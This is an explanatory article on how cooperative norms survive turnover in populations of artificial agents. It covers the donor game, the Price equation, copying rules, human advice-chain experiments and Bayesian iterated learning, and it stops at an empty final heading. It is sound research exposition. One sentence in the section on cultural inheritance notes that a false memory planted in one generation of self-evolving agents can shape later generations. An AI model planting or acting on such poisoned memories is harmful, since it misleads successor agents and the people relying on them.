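# How cooperative norms pass between generations of artificial agents

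## What is passed on when one generation of agents replaces another?

A norm is a pattern of behaviour that members of a group share and expect of one another, and that they may enforce with rewards or punishments. Norms of cooperation, such as helping those who help others, let people benefit from one another without a contract for every favour. Groups of artificial agents (computer programs that choose their own actions to reach a goal) can have norms in the same sense. But their members are soon replaced, because developers release new versions, users switch to rival products, and experimenters deliberately delete the weaker part of a population. This replacement of some or all agents by new ones is called generational turnover, and a norm outlasts it only if the new agents acquire the norm from somewhere. Much of the research on how they do so starts from a small game that evolutionary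 biologists devised to study cooperation among strangers.

### The donor game

In a social dilemma, a group does better when everyone cooperates than when nobody does, but each member gains by leaving cooperation to others. *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity* gives an everyday example: riding public transport without a ticket.

The donor game is a simple social dilemma. One player, the donor, can give up an amount c so that another player, the recipient, gains a larger amount b. Suppose two players each get one turn as donor, with c = 1 and b = 2. If both help, each ends with b − c = 1. If neither helps, each ends with 0. If only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the other player gains 2. Each player is better off by c if they refuse, whatever the other does. Two self-interested players who will never meet again therefore both refuse, and each ends with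 0 instead of the 1 they would have had if both had helped.

In indirect reciprocity, a player helps someone because doing so makes third parties more likely to help that player later, so the two need never meet again. This requires some record of who has helped whom. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, used a very simple record, the image score. A player's score rises by one after helping and falls by one after refusing, and a donor helps only recipients whose score reaches some threshold. In one of their simulations, 100 players with various thresholds met in 125 random pairings per generation and then left offspring in proportion to their earnings. After 166 generations, every player had a threshold of zero, which meant that they helped anyone who had helped at least as often as they had refused.

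In a real population a donor will often know nothing about the recipient. Let q be the chance that the donor knows the recipient's record. A donor who refuses saves c now. When that player is later a recipient, the next donor learns of the refusal with probability q and, if so, withholds b, so the player loses qb on average by refusing. Helping is therefore better for the player if qb > c. Nowak and Sigmund proved that the image-scoring strategy can hold out against players who never help only if qb > c and each generation plays more than (qb + c)/(qb − c) rounds on average. If b is twice c, donors have to know the record more than half the time. If they know it 80% of the time, a generation has to play more than about 4.3 rounds on average.

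Population size matters for the same reason. When about ten onlookers saw each interaction, cooperative strategies made up 90% of a population of 20 over the long run, but only 18% of a population of 100.

### Why refusing has to be respectable

Image scoring proved unstable when Nowak and Sigmund let offspring occasionally differ from their parents, and their simulations ran in cycles. Players who checked scores drove out defectors, who never helped. Then players who helped everybody spread by chance, and once there were enough of them to exploit, the defectors returned.

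A player who helps everybody is a second-order free rider, which Henrich and Boyd define as someone who cooperates in the main activity but leaves others to punish non-cooperators. In the donor game, punishing means refusing to help. Under image scoring, this also hurts the punisher, because refusing lowers their score whatever the reason. When there are no defectors to punish, unconditional helpers earn as much as everyone else, so selection does not keep their numbers down.

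The remedy is justified punishment, which lets a player refuse to help someone in bad standing without losing their own good standing. In *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, Panchanathan and Boyd show that this is enough because players make mistakes. Now and then a well-meaning player fails to help and falls into bad standing. A punisher who meets such a player keeps c, the payoff that an unconditional helper gives up. This slight advantage stops the slow drift towards indiscriminate helping. The model also implies that a norm's stability is no evidence that the norm is good, because the threat of exclusion from mutual aid can sustain almost any behaviour that makes an individual lose less than they gain from mutual aid, even if the total loss exceeds the benefit to the group.

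Theorists now usually split a norm into an action rule (whom to help) and an assessment rule (how an action changes the actor's reputation). If reputations are only ever good or bad, there are 16 possible action rules and 256 assessment rules, hence 4,096 norms. Just eight of them, the "leading eight", keep cooperation stable over a broad range of benefits and costs. Murase, Kim and Baek (2022), in *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations*, list what the eight have in common:

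- Good players help each other and stay good.
- Anyone who refuses a good player becomes bad.
- A good player refuses a bad one and stays good.
- A bad player becomes good again by helping a good one.

Murase and colleagues point out that without the third property, the norm is essentially image scoring. Actual people's judgments may be less clear-cut. In the experiments reported in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, participants judged a justified refusal to be neither good nor bad.

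The split matters for inheritance because a newcomer can learn only half of the norm. One who has learned to help good players but thinks badly of anyone who refuses to help has learned the half that fails on its own.

### What kind of agents these are

Two kinds of agent appear in the experiments. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. It observes its situation, takes an action, receives a number as a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions which paid well become more likely. The simplest such agents keep a table with an estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, put agents of this sort into the donor game with image scoring and found nearly the same condition as for evolving populations, γqb > c. The new factor γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward one step later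 counts compared with a reward now. So an agent that cares little about the future will not learn to help even if every record is public. (These agents refused bad recipients by design, and only had to learn what to do with good ones.)

More capable agents use a neural network instead of the table. A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights, which determine what the network does. A large language model is a very large neural network that is trained on text and produces text. Its input is called the prompt, and a system prompt is a set of standing instructions at the start of it. A language-model agent is a large language model plus software that lets it act, for instance by transferring money or saving notes.

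The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "base model" for the product of the first stage of training, before any refinement. People who run agent populations use the term more loosely, for whatever finished model the agents run on, and that is the usual meaning in work on cooperation.

A language-model agent normally keeps what it learns during a game in text that it can reread, not in its weights, so deleting the text erases what it learned. In a reinforcement-learning agent that is still training, experience directly updates the agent's table or weights.

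### Evolution without genes

Biologists use three conditions from *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) to judge whether a population will evolve: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in these differences. People who study culture generally call these conditions variation, selection and transmission. Lewontin wrote that any mechanism of inheritance would do, including culture.

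In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a population to meet the three conditions and little else. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic questions for pay.

- *Variation:* the agents differed only in their system prompts.
- *Selection:* an agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and the researchers removed it.
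- *Transmission:* each replacement received a system prompt that the model had rewritten from the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

The researchers did not tell the agents how they were paid or whether their answers were right. When the researchers fined wrong answers, accuracy still rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. When they instead charged for every token (a word or piece of a word) an agent produced, accuracy fell to 10%, because the prompts that survived were those that led to short answers with little working.

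This experiment does not involve cooperation, but it includes a neutral control, which many cooperation experiments lack. In the control, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and copied prompts from random survivors. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs that change is not statistically significant, so it could be noise. If it is real, about half of the improvement in the first market came from the way the model rewrites prompts rather than from selection. A transmission bias is a systematic change of this kind, made to a strategy while an agent learns or rewrites it, whether or not the change makes the strategy more successful. In a population with norms, such a bias could look like moral progress or decline.

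Cultural inheritance differs from genetic inheritance, in which genes pass from parent to child and are copied very accurately. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) note in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* that a cultural trait can come from any member of the population, can change a good deal as it is passed on and still count as inherited, and is often designed on purpose. Culture also passes on what individuals learned during their lives. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore calls the inheritance of agents' memories "Lamarckian", after the old theory that animals pass on acquired traits, and warns that a false memory planted in one generation can shape the behaviour of later ones.

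### Three routes of inheritance

A successor can get its predecessor's behaviour by copying weights, by imitation, or by reading.

**Copying weights** passes on the most. The new network starts with the same numbers as the old one, so it has the same behavior, including any habits that nobody noticed or wanted. In population-based training, for example, a program trains many networks at once and regularly overwrites the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones. This fits neither side of the comparison with biology very well, because weights are copied at least as accurately as genes but contain what the network learned.

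**Imitation** does not require access to the other agent's internals. In many models, the imitator compares earnings and copies whoever did better. The simulations in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) work this way over 2,000 generations. An imitator copies another agent's choice of language model or its general attitude, then draws a new strategy of that type, so the details of the original strategy are not passed on. An agent that learns by watching sees what others do but not why. A donor who refuses to give to a cheat looks the same as one who is merely greedy, so an onlooker who does not know the recipient's record could easily mistake the punishment for greed and learn the wrong lesson.

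**Reading** can convey the reason for an action. A written strategy can state the assessment rule outright ("do not think less of someone who refuses a cheat"), and text can reach agents who never met its author. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated societies of language-model agents, treats such lasting documents as a channel of inheritance separate from which agents survive. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), language-model agents propose norms in plain language and vote on them, and the whole group then receives the winning text.

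A text can pass on only what its writer understood and had room for. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) used 56 small artificial worlds with hidden rules to compare one agent that played eight times and kept its full history with a chain of eight agents that each played once and left the next a note of at most 300 characters. The eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had done after four games. Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. The length limit was not the main cause, since the designers' own notes fitted the complete rules into 300 characters. Changing agents was not the main cause either, since successors who received the full records lost nothing. When writers could look at the records of all earlier games, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where it was largest. The hidden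 rules were facts about a puzzle, so the percentages may not carry over to norms. The problem itself probably does, because the point of punishing a cheat may also take several rounds to become visible.

In practice, the routes occur together. A language-model agent that reads its predecessor's strategy usually runs on the same weights as well. If the two agents behave alike, the text may be the reason, or the weights may produce that behavior even without the text. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to change either the text or the weights and hold the other fixed.

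What is passed on also depends on how many agents are replaced at once. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, the whole generation is replaced, and newcomers inherit strategies but not reputations, so each starts with a score of zero. Liu's chain also uses full replacement, with only one agent present at a time. Generations overlap in other experiments. Pilgrim and colleagues replaced at most about two agents in twenty per round on average, and in the donor-game experiment that Vallinder and Hughes ran on 2024 models, six survivors played alongside six newcomers. With overlap, a newcomer who refuses to help someone the norm says to help meets players who already hold the norm and can refuse to help in return. After full replacement there are no such players, so the new generation has to work out again for itself whatever the weights or notes left out.

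## How can a norm survive when the agents who hold it are replaced?

When new agents replace older ones, a norm can change either because the newcomers learn mainly from agents who were not typical of the population or because they behave differently from the agents they learned from. In 1970 the evolutionary theorist George Price published an equation that splits any change in a population's average behaviour into these two parts.

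### Selection and transmission bias

Let z be the trait in question, say the percentage of its resources that an agent gives away. Let w be the number of descendants the agent has in the next generation, counting the agent itself if it survives, and let Δz be the average difference between those descendants and the agent. A bar over a letter means the population average. Dividing the standard form in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) by w̄ gives

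Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The covariance term, Cov(w, z), measures selection. It is positive if generous agents leave more descendants than stingy ones, and negative if they leave fewer. The other term, E(wΔz), measures transmission bias. It averages Δz across agents, weighting each agent by its number of descendants, so agents with none do not count.

Suppose four agents give away 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The two that give the least earn the most, so they survive and gain one heir each, while the other two disappear.

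| Agent gives | Descendants (w) | Next generation if heirs copy exactly | Next generation if heirs give 40 points more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 2 | 20%, 20% | 20%, 60% |
| 40% | 2 | 40%, 40% | 40%, 80% |
| 60% | 0 | none | none |
| 80% | 0 | none | none |
| **Mean: 50%** | **1** | **30%** | **50%** |

With exact copying, selection lowers the mean from 50% to 30%. To restore it, each heir has to give 40 points more than the agent it copies, because the two survivors keep giving the same amount and the heirs have to make up for them as well. If the survivors left too and had two heirs each, 20 points per heir would be enough.

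Suppose instead that the norm punishes free riders so heavily that the two most generous agents earn the most. Selection then raises the mean to 70%, and the heirs would have to give 40 points less than their models to bring the mean back to 50%.

In the last column of the table, the average is unchanged because selection lowered it by 20 points and transmission bias raised it by 20. An experimenter who recorded only the average would mistake this for a stable norm. Separating the two effects also requires knowing which agents descended from which. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) lists this among the four things the equation needs.

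A neutral control, in which agents survive at random, removes selection on average and leaves only the effect of copying. This effect is not quite the same as the transmission term, which covers only agents that leave descendants, because random survivors include all sorts of agents. *Natural selection. IV* gives the example of very sick individuals who would pass on a badly distorted trait if they reproduced. They don't reproduce, so the distortion never enters the population.

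The same thing could happen with strategies. If rewriting added 40 points to the two stingy strategies in the table and nothing to the generous ones, a control with random survivors would show an average rise of 10 points. Subtracting this from the observed change of zero would suggest that selection lowered the population's average by 10 points, when it really lowered it by 20. So a control shows that rewriting matters, but it gives rewriting's exact share of the change only if rewriting shifts winners and losers by the same amount.

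### Who copies whom

Price's equation sorts a change after it has happened and predicts nothing by itself. For a prediction, a model needs a rule for who copies whom. One common rule is the Moran process, which *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) describes as a simple birth-death process:

1. Give each agent a fitness, which rises with what it earned in the game.
2. Draw one agent to reproduce, with a chance proportional to its fitness.
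3. Draw another agent at random, whatever it earned, and put a copy of the first in its place.

In a population of five helpers with a fitness of 1 and five defectors with a fitness of 2, the agent that reproduces is a defector with probability 10/15, or two thirds. The agent that disappears is a helper half the time. In one step, the population therefore gains a defector with probability 1/3, gains a helper with probability 1/6, and otherwise stays the same. *Evolutionary games on graphs* points out that the same arithmetic describes an agent that stays alive but replaces its own strategy with another agent's.

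The Fermi rule (the name comes from a formula in physics) is a more direct model of imitation:

1. Pick two agents at random, a learner and a role model.
2. Compare the learner's payoff, π_f, with the role model's, π_r.
3. Let the learner adopt the role model's strategy with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(λ(π_f − π_r))).

The number λ sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. If λ is 0, the learner copies half the time regardless of earnings, and strategies spread or vanish by luck alone. If λ is 1, a learner copies a role model who earned one unit more than it did with probability 0.73, and one who earned one unit less with probability 0.27. If λ is very large, learners always copy role models who earned more than they did and never copy those who earned less.

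The rules also respond differently to a bonus that every agent receives. Adding ten units to each payoff changes nothing under the Fermi rule, because its formula uses only the difference between payoffs. In the Moran process, if fitness equals payoff, the same bonus makes selection much weaker, because payoffs of 1 and 2 become 11 and 12, which are proportionally much closer.

### Why copying the best-paid favours defectors

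Consider the donor game without any records, in a population of N players of whom k are helpers. Everybody meets everybody else once as donor and once as recipient. Per opponent, a helper earns b(k − 1)/(N − 1) − c on average and a defector earns bk/(N − 1). The defector is ahead by

c + b/(N − 1).

The number of helpers has dropped out. A defector is ahead by the same amount whether nearly everyone helps or hardly anyone does. A larger benefit doesn't rescue the helpers either, since defectors receive it too. (It makes things very slightly worse, because a helper cannot receive their own help.)

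*Universality of weak selection* (2010) shows that under the Fermi rule, the odds of losing a helper rather than gaining one depend only on the difference in payoff between defectors and helpers. With 100 players, b = 2, c = 1 and λ = 1, this difference is about 1.02, so each change is about 2.8 times as likely to remove a helper as to add one. Defection takes over even though a population of helpers earns more than one of defectors.

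Under a norm that includes punishment, defectors do worse than helpers once their expected penalty F exceeds c + b/(N − 1). The same habit of copying the players with the highest payoffs then spreads helping. In indirect reciprocity, the penalty is the help that a defector no longer receives. But if punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, agents need a reason to keep doing it.

Robert Axelrod simulated this problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). Players who saw somebody cheat could punish the cheat, but doing so lowered their own score, and players with higher scores left more copies. Willingness to punish therefore tended to fade, and cheating could then return. When Axelrod added a metanorm, under which players also punished anyone who had let a cheat go unpunished, the norm held. It helps that a single trait in the model, vengefulness, governs both kinds of punishment,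 so no player can punish cheats while avoiding the loss from punishing the lenient.

### Competition between groups

Cooperation can also spread without punishment if groups compete and differ enough from each other. In an example with two groups of ten players, each helper puts 1 into their group's pot, where it grows to 5 and is split equally among all ten members. Players then have offspring in proportion to their earnings.

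| | Group A | Group B | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpers before | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 50% |
| Each helper earns | 3 | 0 | |
| Each defector earns | 4 | 1 | |
| Offspring of helpers | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Offspring of defectors | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Helpers after | 75% | 0% | 60% |

The share of helpers falls within both groups but rises from 50% to 60% overall, because the group with more helpers has four times as many offspring. Price's equation can also separate these effects, by splitting selection into between-group and within-group parts. Here selection between groups adds 18 percentage points and selection within groups subtracts 8.

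Group A keeps losing helpers, and if its members mix freely with everyone else, the difference between the groups disappears, along with Group A's advantage. The advantage lasts only if something keeps the groups different as individuals come and go. In Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd's theory of cultural group selection, conformity and punishment do this. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008), in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*, review some laboratory evidence that fits the theory.

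Gürerk and colleagues let people choose between a society in which members could punish free riders and one in which they couldn't. Only about a third chose the society with punishment at first, but by the end nearly everyone had moved there. This is good evidence that people leave groups whose norms serve them badly, but weaker evidence for selection between groups, because no group died out or founded new ones, and each person could compare the two societies and move.

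### Copying the majority, and the pace of replacement

Conformist copying means adopting the most common behaviour more often than its share of the population. If 60% of a group are helpers, a learner who copies one random member has a 60% chance of becoming a helper, so the share of helpers stays the same on average. A learner who copies the majority of three random members has a 65% chance. That chance is 90% in a group with 80% helpers and 35% in a group with 40% helpers.

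Conformist learners ignore rare behavior, so conformity protects a population of helpers against a few defectors with high payoffs, and a population of defectors against a few helpers. It therefore preserves whatever norm a group already has, and it can't explain how a good one became common. People also vary in how much they conform. In a 2008 experiment by Efferson and colleagues that Mesoudi and Whiten describe, about 70% of those who could see the others' choices followed the majority, and the other 30% ignored it.

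When selection is weak, the number of agents replaced at once has little effect on it. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) reports that the Wright–Fisher process, which replaces a whole generation in one step, then behaves much like the Moran process, which replaces one agent at a time. With conformist learners, the pace of replacement can matter a great deal, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that each round a fixed share of a large group leaves and is replaced by newcomers without the norm. Each newcomer looks at three random members, who may include other new arrivals, and copies the majority. Existing members never change.

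- If 10% leave each round, the norm settles at about 93% of the group.
- If more than one in nine (about 11%) leave each round, the norm eventually dies out, even if everyone held it at the start.
- If newcomers look only at veterans, a norm that everyone holds survives any turnover short of complete replacement.

The one-in-nine threshold is specific to this rule, and real learners will have a different one. More generally, a high replacement rate harms a norm mostly because it lets newcomers learn from one another.

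### What happens when people are replaced

Psychologists began testing this on people long before there were artificial agents to test. In an experiment by Jacobs and Campbell (1961), participants sat in a dark room and said aloud how far a point of light moved. The light was fixed, but a fixed light seems to drift in complete darkness. In one condition, described in *How can you capture cultural dynamics?*, one real participant sat with two confederates of the experimenters, who reported unusually large movements, and the participant came to report large movements too. The experimenters then replaced the confederates one at a time with new participants, and after that they kept replacing whichever participant had been there longest.

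Mesoudi and Whiten report that traces of the exaggeration lasted four or five generations after the last confederate had left. The estimates then returned to those of groups that had never met a confederate. Nobody earned more by exaggerating or by being accurate, so selection played no part. Each newcomer adopted most of the norm but moved it slightly towards what they saw for themselves, and after a few generations these small changes had erased it.

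When Lynne Zucker repeated the experiment in 1977, some participants were told that they were part of an organisation whose members come and go while its offices stay the same, and they passed on the arbitrary norm more faithfully. Stating the rule plainly also seems to help. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, the first people in a chain read that imaginary creatures called Glerks "are not allowed to eat purple berries", and each person's account went to the next. Bare prohibitions like the original fell from 91% of accounts in the first generation to 63% in the fourth, but people in the fourth generation still judged on average that eating the berries was forbidden.

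A tradition that benefits its followers is more likely to last than an arbitrary one. In *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving*, Baum, Richerson and colleagues had groups of four agree on whether to solve a red or a blue word puzzle. Every 12 minutes a newcomer replaced one member, for 10 to 15 generations. A red puzzle paid each person 10 cents, while a blue one paid 25 cents but came with a forced pause of one, two or three minutes. Since a puzzle took about a minute, red earned roughly 10 cents a minute, and blue earned roughly 12.5, 8.3 or 6.3 cents, depending on the pause.

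With the three-minute pause, all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation. With the two-minute pause most did, though two groups later swung temporarily towards blue. With the one-minute pause, groups leaned only weakly towards blue and wavered a lot. Old members explained the choice to new ones, sometimes giving false reasons. Everyone in a group earned the same, so nobody could profit by breaking the tradition. A cooperative norm also has to survive when members can profit by breaking it. *The cultural transmission of cooperative norms* cites an earlier finding that people adapt more readily to selfish norms than to cooperative ones.

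### When advice helps

Economists have run experiments in which each departing player writes advice for a successor. Every player has exactly one successor, however well or badly they did, so the selection term in Price's equation is zero. Any change between generations therefore comes from transmission or chance.

*Social Learning and Coordination Conventions in Inter-Generational Games* (Schotter and Sopher, 2000, a working paper that became a journal article in 2003) used a game in which two players each choose option 1 or option 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. If both choose 1, the first player gets 150 and the second gets 50, and if both choose 2, the payoffs are reversed. Each pair played once, and then another pair replaced it. Players also received half of what their successors earned, which gave them a reason to advise their successors well.

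| What players received | Generations that coordinated |
| --- | --- |
| Advice and the full history of play | 47 of 81 (58%) |
| Advice and only the previous generation's play | 39 of 80 (49%) |
| The full history but no advice | 19 of 66 (29%) |

Advice clearly mattered more than history. But two people tossing coins would choose the same option half the time, and groups with advice did only about that well or slightly better. Groups without advice did much worse, because players tended to hold out for the option that favoured them and expect the other side to give in. Advice partly corrected this. It also gave rise to conventions, including a run of nine generations on option 2, which would be unlikely by chance.

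When both players had chosen option 1, the second player had earned only a third as much as the first. Even so, 14 of 16 second players told their successors to stick with it, but only 6 of the 16 successors followed their predecessors' advice. A norm that treats one side badly can thus break down when it is passed on, even if the disadvantaged players recommend it. Each line of the table comes from a single chain of players, so chance events in an early generation could have affected every later one.

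Coordination is easier than cooperation, because no player gains by deviating once all expect the same option. Chaudhuri, Graziano and Maitra (2006), in *Social Learning and Norms in a Public Goods Experiment with Inter-Generational Advice*, tested advice in a social dilemma. Five players each received 10 tokens in each of ten rounds and could put any number of them into a common account. The experimenters doubled the total and divided it equally. Each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor lost 0.6. Yet each player ended a round with 20 tokens if everyone gave everything, compared with 10 if nobody gave anything.

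After ten rounds, five new players took over. In some chains, each newcomer read private advice from one predecessor. In others, all five read the same sheet with everyone's advice. In a third set, they read that sheet and the experimenter also read it aloud.

| Advice | Average contribution | Generations 1, 2, 3 | Suggested opening contribution, generations 1, 2, 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | | |
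| Private | 48% | 48%, 58%, 55% | 6.8, 7.9, 6.3 tokens |
| Shared on paper | 38% | 38%, 31%, 15% | 7.0, 3.0, 3.4 tokens |
| Shared and read aloud | 64% | 63%, 75%, 70% | 8.4, 8.8, 9.3 tokens |

The averages include the later generations that some chains had. Only the chains with advice read aloud built up a norm of giving and kept it. Private advice left contributions about where they were without any advice. Advice on a shared sheet coincided with a collapse in contributions, during which nearly 40% of players told their successors to give nothing.

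To measure the effect of reading advice aloud, Chaudhuri and colleagues gave the same five pieces of advice to eight more groups and read them aloud to half of the groups. Contributions averaged 64.5% with the reading and 51.5% without it. This 13-point difference is about half the gap between the chains with reading and those without. The rest presumably came from the advice itself, which grew more insistent over the generations when it was read aloud and more cynical when it wasn't.

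Reading the advice aloud mattered, even though everyone already had a copy, because just over half of the players were conditional cooperators, who gave about as much as they expected others to give. Such players need to believe that giving is a good idea and that the others believe so too, and hearing the advice together makes the second belief easier to hold. The correlation between players' expectations after reading the advice and their first contributions was highest in the groups that had heard it aloud (0.72, against about 0.55 in the others). These were also the only groups in which players who had given less than average tended to raise their contributions in the next round.

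Players also advised their successors to give more than they themselves gave at the end of the game. In the chains with reading, players gave an average of 4.6 tokens in their last round, but the third generation told successors to start with 9.3. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the advice was about the first round and contributions always fell towards the end. Still, a successor who learned only by watching the final rounds would have picked up a much weaker norm than the written one.

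Advice can also affect the two sides of an exchange differently. *Trust and trustworthiness in games* studied a game in which one player sends money to another, who may send some back. When players passed advice down the generations, senders sent less and recipients tended to return more.

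## Why might a chain of learners drift towards its own prior?

In Jacobs and Campbell's dark room, small changes by each newcomer eventually erased the inherited exaggeration. Something similar can happen in iterated learning, where each learner in a chain learns from the previous learner's output. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analysed chains of learners who reason by the rules of probability. They showed that, under certain conditions, such a chain eventually settles at the learners' prior, meaning what they leaned towards before they saw any evidence, regardless of what the first learner believed.

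Griffiths and Kalish wrote about languages, but their mathematics applies to any set of hypotheses, including norms. They suggest thinking of the prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before adopting a hypothesis. A learner may pick up a norm with a high prior after one or two observations, and a norm with a low prior only after many. The prior need not be inborn. Experience from other situations, limited memory and the peculiarities of the learning method all contribute to it.

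The basic model has one learner per generation. The learner observes some data d, such as a few of its predecessor's moves in the donor game, and uses Bayes's rule to work out how probable each norm h now is:

P(h|d) = P(d|h) P(h) / P(d)

P(h) is the prior, P(d|h) is the probability that an agent with norm h would produce the data d, and P(d) is the average of that probability over all norms, weighted by their priors. The result, P(h|d), is the posterior. The learner then adopts one norm and acts on it, with occasional mistakes, and the next learner observes those actions.

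Each learner sees only its immediate predecessor's behaviour, so its norm depends on the predecessor's norm and not directly on any earlier one. This makes the sequence of norms a Markov chain. Its stationary distribution gives each norm a probability that stays the same from one generation to the next.

### Why sampling leads back to the prior

The proof assumes that learners sample from the posterior, so a learner whose posterior for a norm is 80% adopts that norm 80% of the time. Now suppose that some learner in the chain holds each norm h with probability P(h), exactly as in the prior. The next learner then sees data d with probability P(d), the same number that it uses in Bayes's rule, and adopts norm h with probability

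Σ P(h|d) P(d) = Σ P(d|h) P(h) = P(h) Σ P(d|h) = P(h)

where each sum runs over all possible data. The first step is Bayes's rule with P(d) moved to the other side. The last step works because the probabilities of everything a holder of norm h might do add up to 1. So once the chain's probabilities match the prior, they stay there.

By a standard theorem about Markov chains, the chain has only one stationary distribution and approaches it from any starting point, provided that every norm can eventually give way to every other and the chain doesn't run in a fixed cycle. Intuitively, the influence of the first learner's data fades because they enter the chain only once, while every generation applies the prior again.

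A chain of learners follows the same procedure as Gibbs sampling, a statistical method in which a computer draws one unknown quantity given another, then the other given the first, and repeats this until the draws follow the joint distribution of the two. In the chain, the two quantities are norms and behaviour. Results about Gibbs sampling therefore apply to the chain, including the result that the distance to the final distribution shrinks geometrically.

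### An example with two norms

Suppose there are only two norms, "donate" with a prior of 0.7 and "withhold" with a prior of 0.3. Each learner sees its predecessor act once. In 10% of cases the observation is misleading, because the predecessor slipped or the learner misread the action.

A learner who sees a donation gives "donate" a posterior of 0.63/(0.63 + 0.03), or about 0.95. After a refusal, the posterior is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.27), or about 0.21. The successor of a donor sees a donation 90% of the time, and the successor of a withholder sees one 10% of the time. The chances of adopting "donate" are therefore:

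- after a donor, 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.21 ≈ 0.88
- after a withholder, 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.21 ≈ 0.28

In the long run, the share θ of generations that donate must satisfy θ = 0.88θ + 0.28(1 − θ). This gives θ = 0.28/(0.28 + 0.12) = 0.70, which is the prior.

If the first learner withholds, the chance that a learner donates is 28% one generation later, then 45%, 55% and 61% in the next three. If the first learner donates, the chance is 88%, then 81%, 76% and 74%. After ten generations, the chance is within half a percentage point of 70% in both chains.

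Any one chain still keeps switching between the two norms. "Donate" lasts about 8.3 generations on average before a learner drops it, and "withhold" lasts about 3.6. Griffiths and Kalish show that the same long-run split also describes a very large population in which each newcomer learns from one randomly chosen member. About 70% of that population holds "donate" at any given time, while individual lines of descent keep switching.

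### Learners who pick the likeliest norm

It may seem more sensible for a learner to adopt whichever norm has the highest posterior. This small change has large effects.

With a prior of 0.7 for "donate" and 10% noise, a learner who sees a refusal considers "withhold" more probable (79% against 21%) and adopts it, while one who sees a donation adopts "donate". Every learner therefore copies what it sees, each norm is lost 10% of the time, and the long-run share of "donate" is 0.5. Any other prior between 0.5 and 0.9 would give the same share. With 40% noise, "donate" is still more probable after a refusal (61%), so every learner adopts it whatever it sees, and the share is 1. A chain of samplers has a long-run share of 0.7 at both noise levels.

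Maximising can also turn a slight preference into a strong one. Suppose both norms prescribe the same action in half of all situations, so half of the observations carry no information. After such an observation, a sampler adopts "donate" 70% of the time, but a maximiser always does. With 10% noise in the other half, the maximisers' long-run share of "donate" is 92%, whether the prior for "donate" is 0.7 or 0.51.

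Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths found the same effect in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, using a model with 256 possible languages, four of them perfectly regular. Their learners slightly preferred regularity, which gave those four languages a combined prior of 2.3%, compared with 1.6% if all languages had been equally probable. In chains of maximisers, the four made up 58% of the long-run distribution when each learner saw ten examples, and 84% when each saw only three. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths extended the work in 2007. According to Kirby's summary in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (2017), they found that regular languages become dominant only if learners prefer them, but the strength of that preference doesn't affect how dominant they become.

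### The bottleneck and selection

The bottleneck is the limited amount of information that one generation passes to the next. For learners that sample their hypotheses from the posterior, the bottleneck affects how fast the chain converges to the prior, but not where it ends. Griffiths and Kalish (2005) state in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning* that the chain converges faster when the data are less informative. This is because a learner that sees little has to rely more on its prior.

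All this leaves out selection, the other half of Price's equation. In *Coevolution of Lexical Meaning and Pragmatic Use*, Brochhagen, Franke and van Rooij (2018) combine selection and learning in a formula that first reweights each type by its success and then applies learning errors. If every type is equally successful, the formula reduces to iterated learning alone.

Suppose that newcomers choose donors as their teachers at 0.8 times the rate at which they choose withholders, perhaps because withholders earn more. If x is the share of donors now, the share in the next generation is

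x′ = [0.88 × 0.8x + 0.28(1 − x)] / [0.8x + (1 − x)]

The share of donors settles at about 62%. In each generation, selection then removes about five percentage points and learning restores them. If newcomers copied their teachers perfectly, the same selection would shrink "donate" from half of the population to under 1% in 21 generations. With these learners, "donate" can't die out, because 28% of newcomers would become donors even if nobody learned from a donor.

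With selection, the bottleneck affects the outcome for samplers too. The figures below come from the same formulas, applied to learners who see more of their teacher's actions.

| Actions each learner sees | Generations for a chain starting at "withhold" to come within one point of 70% | Long-run share of "donate", no selection | Long-run share, donors copied at 0.8 times the rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
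| 1 | 9 | 70% | 62% |
| 3 | 36 | 70% | 33% |
| 5 | 121 | 70% | 12% |

More faithful learning reduces donation here because it preserves the effects of selection, which favours agents that donate less. If selection favoured donors, more faithful learning would help them. The less faithfully each generation learns from the last, the more the population's behaviour reflects its built-in leanings, good or bad, rather than the effects of selection.

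### Where the result breaks down

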